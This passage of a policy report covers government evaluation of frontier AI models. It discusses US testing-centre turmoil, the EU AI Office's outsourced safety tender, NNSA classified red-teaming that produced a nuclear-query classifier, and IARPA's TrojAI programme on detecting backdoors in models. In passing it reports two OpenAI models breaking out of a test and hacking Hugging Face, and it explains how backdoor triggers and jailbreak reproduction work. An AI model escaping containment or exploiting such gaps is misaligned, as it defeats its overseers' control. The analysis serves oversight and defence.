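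This last finding is more useful than the accuracy figures because it points to a specific fault in the safeguards, which developers could try to correct. An accuracy of 67 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how human chemists, or beginners with a search engine, would do on the same questions. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. A question set can test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, but finding out whether novices could use that knowledge requires an uplift study with real novices.

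The arrangement is cheap for the government because the law on CRADAs lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to its partner, but not money. Scale would therefore have had to cover its own costs or find the money elsewhere. FedScoop does not report how much Scale spent or who owns the questions. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, stresses that the test data is held out, so that models cannot have learned the answers in training. If Scale controls the questions, the government depends on it to keep them secret, including from any AI developers among its private customers. The government can keep using the test after the partnership ends if it controls the questions itself.

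Scale's reward is likely to come later, from future customers for whom this first benchmark, made at the company's expense, serves as a demonstration. Fenkell calls DualChem a possible "blueprint" and says the company could build similar tests in any domain the government cares about. This gives Scale a reason to do good work, which a contractor on a fixed fee might lack, but an equally strong reason to present the result as a success and more tests as urgently needed.

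Fenkell accepts that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. To do that, it needs chemists and machine-learning researchers who understand the test. The Bureau of the Budget raised this concern in 1962, and it applies with more force to a centre with $10 million a year. CAISSI has some of that understanding because it chose the subject and took part in the work. If Scale built ten such benchmarks, the same few officials would have to follow all of them.

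The centre now has partners other than Scale. It has a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy.

### Two departures and a gap in publication

In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the centre and dismissed them within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, then took over as acting director while continuing to run NIST. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

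The Associated Press reported that the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking why in August. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. Its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out before that model's weights were released, when they were expected by 27 July. Any halt therefore began in late July or August, soon after Fall's resignation.

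The centre's silence later ended in part. NIST's list has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. The guidance uses the centre's new name, so it dates from the autumn, perhaps after the Associated Press's article. The silence about American models has lasted longer, and the list shows no test report on them like the two from 2024. The centre had agreements with five American developers by then, but the public learned less from the five agreements than from the first two.

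### The June executive order

While the centre was losing its directors, the government set up a second way to get access to new models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs a group of national security agencies to develop secret tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", companies that run critical infrastructure and can use the models early.

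Thirty days would be much longer than the week outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is a maximum, and the scheme is voluntary. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences, clearance or permits for new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes.

The threshold is classified, and there are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Secrecy about the tests is easy to justify, since the questions may reveal what the agencies know about attacks and a developer could train a model on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead to the NSA director both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it. If the standard is poor, no outside expert is in a position to notice. In Stein and colleagues' terms, one body would both develop the test and judge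 the evidence, with no one to check either step.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards. These centres work for government sponsors under agreements that restrict their outside work. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on fees from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation admits that an extra assessor would add expense and delay. The assessor's independence would also be limited, because the centres the Federation names already work for the agencies whose tests they would assess. They would be well placed to catch technical errors, but would find it harder to tell a sponsor that its whole approach was wrong.

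CAISI has some role in the administration's plans for testing models before release, but its task list gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. The NSA makes the most sensitive decisions.

### Closer to the White House

Around April, the month the centre's first director lost the job, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. Kratsios is the president's science adviser and Cairncross is the national cyber director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* is a Reuters story about the plan, based on an article in The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally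 to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. No one has produced an example of officials changing a finding, but they could also exert control by choosing which models to test and which reports to publish. The centre has recently published detailed reports on Chinese models and almost nothing on American ones. Political pressure could explain this, but so could confidentiality in the agreements with American developers or a shortage of staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks that treating model safety as a matter of national security gives the executive more secrecy and discretion, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

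The case for the move is that a testing centre achieves little if no one with power listens to it. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Supporters quoted by the Associated Press expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. AISI's letter to Burnham is an example of what closeness to a head of government can do for a technical body, although AISI published that letter, and its directors put their names to views that were awkward for the industry.

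So far the centre has had more of the drawbacks than the benefits. Its allocation was still $10 million in November. Its new managers have been no more permanent than its directors. The White House replaced Cairncross that month, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, although he had implemented the June order. His successor, Kirsten Davies, has a stronger background in cybersecurity, which may help. But a centre that relies on the favour of particular officials has to win support again whenever one of them leaves.

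The centre's purpose has also become less clear. In September the leading companies signed a White House accord that commits them to using outside auditors, and some have been promoting independent evaluation firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role government testing has if companies are to evaluate themselves or hire others to do it. One answer is that companies have less power over government tests than over outside evaluators, whose access they can limit and whom they can dismiss. Under voluntary agreements, however, companies could still refuse to take part in the government's tests.

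### Proposals in Congress

A commerce secretary can currently rename the centre and change its priorities by announcement, but a statute could give it some protection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. A bill could also set a fixed term for the director or require the centre to publish its results, and either would do more for its independence than money alone.

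Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the next Congress. Voters told pollsters that AI weighed heavily on their choice, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make testing compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would carry out the reviews. Developers would have to hand over each covered model before release, with information about its training, safety tests and planned uses. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers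 would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review by another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from endless delay, but it also means the law would work only if the government had enough skilled staff to finish reviews on time. The NSA has plenty of people with clearances, but it would also need enough who can draw out a language model's full abilities within 60 days, for every covered model and every substantial update.

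## Evaluations bought by tender at the European AI Office

The European Commission already has the kind of legal power over AI models that Gottheimer and Lawler want to give the US government. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Only about 40 of the office's staff work on the most advanced models, so the Commission has bought testing capacity from outside organisations through a €9 million tender to help them.

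### Strong powers, few specialists

Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine a company that ignored them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Unlike AISI, the Commission can now demand access to a model and order the company to restrict it or take it off the market, if it has serious and well-founded grounds to suspect a systemic risk (roughly, a danger of large-scale harm, such as a chemical attack or a loss of control over a model). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on reporting by Politico, puts the maximum fine for refusing access or ignoring an order at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

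Estimates of how many people will use these powers differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a count of 36 in the evaluation unit just before enforcement began, and tportal counted 37. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put the AI safety unit at over 40 in a parliamentary answer cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The AI Office as a whole has about 145 staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which reports that the job will probably take more than 150.

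Dagens PS attributes the slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, the same obstacle the Bureau of the Budget described in 1962. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. The office also began without a lead scientific adviser. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* contrasted this gap with quick hiring in Britain and the United States. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, now holds the adviser post.

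The office has still attracted some strong researchers. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise is less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent or manipulate voters. The Commission is recruiting more people, but a unit of this size is unlikely to have its own specialists in every field it must cover.

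### What the Commission bought

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, bases the purchase on the office's powers under Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the Act to monitor compliance, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks. Contractors provide technical help with these tasks, while the Commission keeps the powers. The Commission divided the work into six lots, and organisations could bid for each separately. The lots were worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post for prospective bidders, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the value of each lot.

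| Lot | Value | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.8 million | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| 2 | €2 million | Cyberattacks, including finding security holes and writing hacking tools |
| 3 | €1.8 million | Loss of control over autonomous or deceptive systems |
| 4 | €1.2 million | Harmful manipulation of people |
| 5 | €1.2 million | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech |
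| 6 | €1.08 million | Software for testing AI agents |

The first five lots involve similar tasks, though their scope varies. The contractor and the AI Office hold workshops to work out how a model could cause the harm in question. The workshops produce a risk model, a set of scenarios, and thresholds for when a risk has become serious. The contractor then builds new tests that only the Commission may use, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments.

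Two further services run for the length of the contract. The Commission can order complex evaluations on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies, and it receives regular briefings on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. Better information would have helped it in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. A contractor's briefing would have been little help if the company had not disclosed the incident.

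Lot 6 pays for software, support for cloud computing, and methods for running agents through complex tasks. AISI's free Inspect framework already does some of this, so a contractor may be able to adapt existing tools.

The largest lot is for hacking, the field in which the Commission's own staff seem to have the most expertise. Hacking may get the most money because realistic tests are expensive to build and run. The sums are modest, at about €3 million a year over three years for the whole tender and €600,000 a year for the weapons lot. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for four people, with nothing left for computing or for the participants in an uplift study.

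### Six months to begin

The call was open by 17 July 2025, and bids were due on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). In the forum post, an employee of a company that helps bidders advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and told all bidders that they would need at least one significant earlier project as a reference. This was practical advice, not the Commission's official selection criteria. He also complained that AI contracts often went to general consultants who knew the paperwork but not the subject.

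FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical research on AI safety, leads the weapons lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling and AI governance. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), by FAR.AI's staff, also names three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice, won the sociotechnical lot. It works with partners including TNO and Algorithm Audit, and with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Neither announcement names the lead contractors for the other lots.

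Technopolis held its first meeting with the Commission in January 2026, and FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February. Work therefore began about six months after the open call. AI companies can release several models in that time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by 1 September it had moved on to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1. If the Commission had opened a tender in response to Mythos Preview, the contractor would probably have started after both successors were finished.

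The Commission avoids repeating this delay by signing contracts that last about three years and include work on demand. It can ask FAR.AI to test a new model without holding another competition. But the contractor needs to have a suitable test ready, because the EU code's 20 business days are too few to design one from scratch. If a contractor began developing a private test in January 2026 and took as long as DualChem did, about 20 months, the test would be ready around September 2027. Until then the Commission would have to rely on public tests.

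A government can also buy research without a competition. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a contract awarded to SaferAI in October 2025 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk. The contract was awarded on the grounds that only one supplier could do the work, and SaferAI was the only bidder. A direct award can save time on a small, specialised task, but the buyer cannot compare offers. The Commission had good reason to want competing bids for €9 million of work across six fields.

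The contractors' announcements describe planned tasks and contain no results. Outsiders may find the work hard to judge even when it is complete, because the new tests will be private to the Commission. The contractors could prepare these tests before August 2026, but the Commission could not yet compel a developer to let anyone run them on an unreleased model.

### Whether a fine could rest on a contractor's test

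A company can challenge a Commission fine in court. With hundreds of millions of euros at stake, it could spend more on attacking a single test than the Commission spent on all six lots. The use of a contractor is probably not the weakest point in the Commission's case, as long as its officials can explain and repeat the test result.

If a red-teamer finds a prompt that makes a model give instructions for a nerve agent, an official with access to the same version of the model can enter the prompt again and count how often it works. Repeating an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps novices, requires new participants and much more time. A dangerous answer that others can reproduce would therefore give the Commission stronger evidence than one contractor's estimate of uplift.

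A reliable jailbreak would not by itself prove that a company had broken the law. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks, and AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. The Commission would have to show that a particular company had done too little. The contractors' thresholds could help define that, but the company would ask who chose them and why, so officials have to be able to defend a threshold as their own decision.

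A company that faces a fine based on a private test will want to see the questions and its model's answers. Disclosing them may make the test useless for later models, but if the Commission withholds them, a court may give the result less weight. The Commission could keep several sets of questions of similar difficulty and disclose only the set used to justify the fine. That would raise the cost of each test, and the contractors' budgets are already small.

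The Commission can also fine a company without test results, for refusing information or access or for failing to carry out an order. A refusal is much easier to prove than what a model can do. In these cases the contractors are most useful earlier, when officials decide which models to examine and what to ask for. Delescluse has said that his unit is already talking to most providers of the most advanced models and can move on to formal requests.

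Officials can also get a second opinion from the Scientific Panel. This group of 60 independent AI experts supports the Act's enforcement and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Panel members who had no part in a contract could review the contractor's methods before the Commission relied on them. This would separate developing a test from judging its results, which is otherwise hard when the same contractor helps set the thresholds, builds the test and runs it.

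### Contractors with other clients and causes

Few organisations can test advanced models well, and AI companies want to hire them too. A contractor that also works for AI developers has a conflict of interest because it earns fees from them, and experience with auditors in other industries suggests that these conflicts can distort results. The description of the work in the tender notice contains no rule on such contractors.

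A sensible rule would require contractors to disclose their clients and bar them from evaluating those clients' models. Excluding every organisation with a commercial tie would be simpler, but it could leave the Commission with too few qualified bidders. In a consortium, a partner without the conflict can take over an evaluation, but the six organisations on the weapons lot have different specialities, so they can't always replace one another.

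Some conflicts of interest could bias an evaluator against the companies. SaferAI was among the organisations behind a July 2026 letter that urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that they wanted this message on the record before the first decisions. SaferAI may be right about enforcement and still do careful technical work, but a fined company could cite the letter as evidence of bias. The Commission could answer this better if its own staff, or a partner with no public position, had repeated the test.

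The contracts could also encourage contractors to exaggerate risks, because a contractor briefs the Commission on new dangers and the Commission may then order extra evaluations from it. Officials need some distance from their suppliers to guard against this, which is hard to keep in a field where both attend the same events. Delescluse spoke at a FAR.AI event in London early in 2026, around the time FAR.AI began work for his unit. Bids had closed months before he was appointed, so this is no sign of favouritism, but he now has to judge the quality of FAR.AI's work.

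Several governments may also come to depend on the same few suppliers. SecureBio (2026) describes its role in the weapons lot as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the American testing centre. The Commission benefits because SecureBio can apply what it learned in the earlier project. But if SecureBio overlooks a way models could help with biological weapons, both the American and the European tests could miss it.

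## Classified testing at US national laboratories

The US government has kept the same laboratories for nuclear weapons research for more than seventy years, changing only the organisations that run them. The European Commission, by contrast, will have to look for testers again when its contracts end in about three years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has used the US laboratories to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear bomb.

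### Government laboratories with private operators

The government owns a national laboratory's land, buildings and equipment, and an outside organisation runs it under a long contract. The scientists work for the operator. AT&T ran Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, before Lockheed Martin did, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over from Lockheed in 2017. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts. Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, took over Los Alamos in 2018. Lawrence Livermore National Security, whose partners include the University of California and Bechtel, has run Livermore since 2007.

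The Energy Department's 17 laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill. The National Nuclear Security Administration also has classified supercomputers for its work on the nuclear weapons stockpile.

This arrangement eases the pay problem that Kennedy took to Congress in 1962, because laboratory staff are outside the civil service pay scales. It also provides continuity, because most staff below the top managers keep their jobs when a new operator takes over. Many projects can share the same guards, vaults, secure computers and staff with security clearances. A contractor with €1.8 million from the European Commission could not set all that up for one project.

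The operator of a national laboratory has less control than the private contractor in Hart and colleagues' model, because the government owns the assets and can replace the operator without losing the staff. It therefore has less opportunity to profit from a shortcut, but probably also less reason to pay for a better method.

Overheads are high because every project helps pay for the secure site, even if its research questions are public. A new employee may wait many months for a clearance, and foreign citizens usually can't get the one required for nuclear weapons secrets, which excludes many machine-learning researchers. The government also depends heavily on the contractor that runs each laboratory, because few organisations can bid for the contract and dissatisfied officials can't easily move secret weapons work to another supplier.

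### Why a company cannot mark its own nuclear test

If a model gives a detailed answer to a question about nuclear weapon design, evaluators can't judge how dangerous the answer is without knowing whether it is correct, and the correct answer may be secret. American law restricts such information to people with a clearance and a need to know it. An AI company can't lawfully hold it unless the government has cleared the company's staff and premises. Employees without access to this information can check whether the model refuses, but they may not be able to tell whether an answer it gives would work.

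The questions are also sensitive, because a weapons designer who keeps asking about one detail reveals that it matters. The NNSA therefore needed the model inside a secure system, where Anthropic's ordinary staff would not see the prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

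Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found. Outsiders therefore do not know whether the testers got anything dangerous out of either model, or how much effort that took.

### From secret tests to a filter

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency prepared the list at a secrecy level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

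Testing the filter was awkward because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran the prompts through the filter, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the process.

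The filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It was right about 96.2 percent of all the prompts. These figures also show roughly what was in the test. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful:

0.052 × h = 0.038

This makes *h* about 73 percent. In a set of 316 prompts, for example, about 231 would be harmful, with 12 of them missed, and 85 would be harmless.

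A filter's failure to flag any of 85 harmless prompts is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 100 would still have a 43 percent chance of flagging none of the 85. In real use, harmless conversations greatly outnumber harmful ones. If that filter screened 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and 10 harmful ones, it would flag about 100 harmless conversations and nine harmful ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

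When Anthropic tried the filter on a portion of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about current events during a period of news about the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught test queries from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic gives no error rate for real conversations, and harmful conversations that the filter misses are hard to count because nobody knows about them.

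The reported accuracy may also be too high if Anthropic measured it on prompts it had used to adjust the filter. AISI keeps separate tasks for elicitation and final scoring to avoid a similar problem. The NNSA could not put its most secret knowledge into a list for people without clearances, so the filter may miss questions that only a weapons designer would recognise as important.

Even so, the project used classified expertise to build a tool that a company can use without access to the classified information. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA.

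### The order against Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Agencies had six months to phase it out. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and was unrelated to the nuclear tests. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

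The order affected much more than the nuclear project. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees. In early March, federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude without risking their government work, according to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026).

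It is unclear whether the nuclear partnership survived. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the president's chief of staff had approved an exception for the National Security Agency, but that agency is separate from the NNSA. American testers also got early access to Mythos 5.1 in September, but this does not show whether the NNSA's work continued.

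Anthropic can keep running the filter without the NNSA because it is on Anthropic's own systems, but it needs the NNSA to update the list of warning signs properly. The NNSA needs new models to look for new weaknesses. A political dispute can therefore cut off the government's own cleared experts from a model, much as AISI lost access later that year.

### A shared taskforce

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is meant to connect these experts with people who know how to test models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the taskforce in November 2024 and chairs it. The first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). They included ten national laboratories, among them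 Pacific Northwest, which announced its membership that year (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

Members of the TRAINS taskforce contribute specialists and equipment, and they develop tests and carry out red-teaming together. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as a rapid-response group that would test the models companies had agreed to submit before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

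This is a sensible approach when a ministry has virologists with clearances but nobody who can get the best out of a language model. It also means the centre doesn't have to hire a specialist in every field, which it could not afford on its small budget. But this leaves the centre dependent on staff whose main jobs are elsewhere. If Los Alamos needs its physicists for weapons work, a taskforce chair in the Commerce Department would find it hard to object.

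The Energy Department's own AI programmes have other aims. The main one, the Genesis Mission, combines the laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up science, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Sandia's STAISYS project, which is closer to model evaluation, tests AI systems in simulations of critical energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. These tests can help a power company decide whether an AI tool is safe to install, but they do not assess whether a chatbot could help a terrorist.

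Two bills would give the department a larger role. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have it run a general evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers could not release a model commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). A narrower House bill from July 2026, tracked in AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the NNSA to set up a programme for nuclear evaluations alone. The House bill fits the laboratories' special advantage better, because the Senate bill would also put the department in charge of risks that people without clearances can study.

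### How much testing needs secrets

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because the government holds the information needed to check a model's answers. In biology, much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, and a private specialist can often judge a model's answer. Anthropic has run a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with help from a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) notes that the participants came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and that Deloitte marked the plans.

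The harder biological tests mainly need better scientists and more time. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It now has to judge whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's tests on Mythos 5.1, urges the company to develop new evaluations with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. A test that used classified data on engineered pathogens would still need government staff, but outsiders could do most of the other work.

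The case for classified testing is less clear for hacking. Private testers can build a practice network and see whether a model breaks into it, and AISI has published results from such tests. Yet the US government keeps its own hacking tests under the June executive order secret. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It does not name the Energy Department, whose laboratories could take part only if the department were included among the "other agencies".

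Secrecy protects what the agencies know about attacks, and it may also have a strategic use. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the scheme's real purpose is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, which it might want to keep private for both attack and defence. But the column concedes that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that the private sector knows more about AI safety. These reasons justify a secret government test alongside public and private ones, but not stopping others from testing.

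When a model test must be secret, the government can still have a second laboratory repeat it, much as Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons designs. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something similar for hacking tests and compares it to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it. A second laboratory would add cost and might share some of the first one's assumptions, but it would at least have the clearances to see the prompts and the expertise to notice if the first team had stopped too early.

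## Commissioned research that ends in a scored test

Two American agencies, DARPA and IARPA, pay several outside teams at once to work on problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and have a separate body measure the results. DARPA is the Defense Department's agency for advanced research, and IARPA does similar work for the intelligence agencies. IARPA has used this method to look for hidden triggers in AI models, and DARPA has used it to get AI systems that repair software without human help. Having a second weapons laboratory repeat a secret test is a different approach, which the US government can use because it already has two laboratories that know how to do the work.

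### Temporary managers and rival teams

DARPA has only about 120 technical staff, who usually stay three to five years, according to its *Alumni Outreach* web page, archived in 2012. A programme manager sets a hard technical goal, chooses outside teams to pursue it and supervises them. Because the job is temporary, the agency can bring in someone who knows a new field without keeping that person for a whole career. But the manager may leave before anyone knows whether the research was useful.

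Managers often fund several approaches to one problem. *The DARPA Model* calls this a "portfolio policy", in which the agency learns which ideas work and the teams learn from one another. This costs more than funding a single team, but officials don't have to know in advance which idea is best.

A scored test helps with the problem of incomplete contracts. Hart and colleagues favoured private suppliers for weapons because a buyer can test a weapon's performance, and a score lets an agency treat research in a similar way. The agency doesn't have to specify how the teams should work, and a team that takes a harmful shortcut should get a lower score. But the test protects only the qualities it measures, and somebody needs enough expertise to build it.

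### TrojAI and its secret test models

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model might read road signs well but mistake a stop sign with a small mark on it for some other sign. IARPA (2024) points out that the trigger can also be something ordinary, as long as it is present only when the attacker wants the model to fail. Normal testing is unlikely to reveal a trojan, because the testers don't know the trigger.

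IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, and the research began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended buyer, who gets a finished model from an outside supplier and can't see how the supplier trained it. Four groups of companies and universities had to write detectors, programs that examine such a model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. NIST led the testing, with help from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia.

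The programme ran in rounds, each with one kind of model. For a typical round, the testers trained many models, planted trojans in about half of them and divided them into three sets:

- The training set was public, so that the teams could develop their detectors on it.
- The test set stayed on NIST's computers. A team could send in a detector about every 12 hours, and NIST ran it without a network connection and posted the score.
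- The holdout set was also secret. NIST used it to check whether a team had raised its test score merely by trial and error.

IARPA did not send the test models to the teams, although that would have been simpler. It wanted a tool that worked without researchers, who could have examined each model by hand if they had received it.

These precautions seem to have worked. The testers later checked the February 2021 image classifier round and found that detectors did about as well on its holdout set as on its test set. But detectors often did much worse on models from other rounds, even when both rounds used image classifiers. NIST warns on the leaderboard that each score applies only to its dataset and doesn't measure a detector's general quality.

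### Choosing the score

TrojAI's first main score was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model the probability *p* of containing a trojan, its loss on that model is:

−ln *p* if the model has a trojan

−ln(1 − *p*) if the model is clean

A lower average loss is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 gets 0.69. A detector that gives every trojaned model 0.6 and every clean model 0.4 separates them perfectly but still has a loss of 0.51. A detector that is right 99 times out of 100 but once gives a clean model a probability of 1 of being trojaned has an infinite loss. The teams learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, which didn't help them tell trojaned models from clean ones.

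The programme eventually changed its main score to the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that answers 0.6 for every trojaned model and 0.4 for every clean one scores a perfect 1.

### What the detectors found

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the trained network. It is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a trojan changes too little to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards, searching for an input that would set off a trojan if there were one. It needs much more computing power, and it was arguably the more successful method. The best results with trigger inversion that Reese and colleagues report for several of the rounds were:

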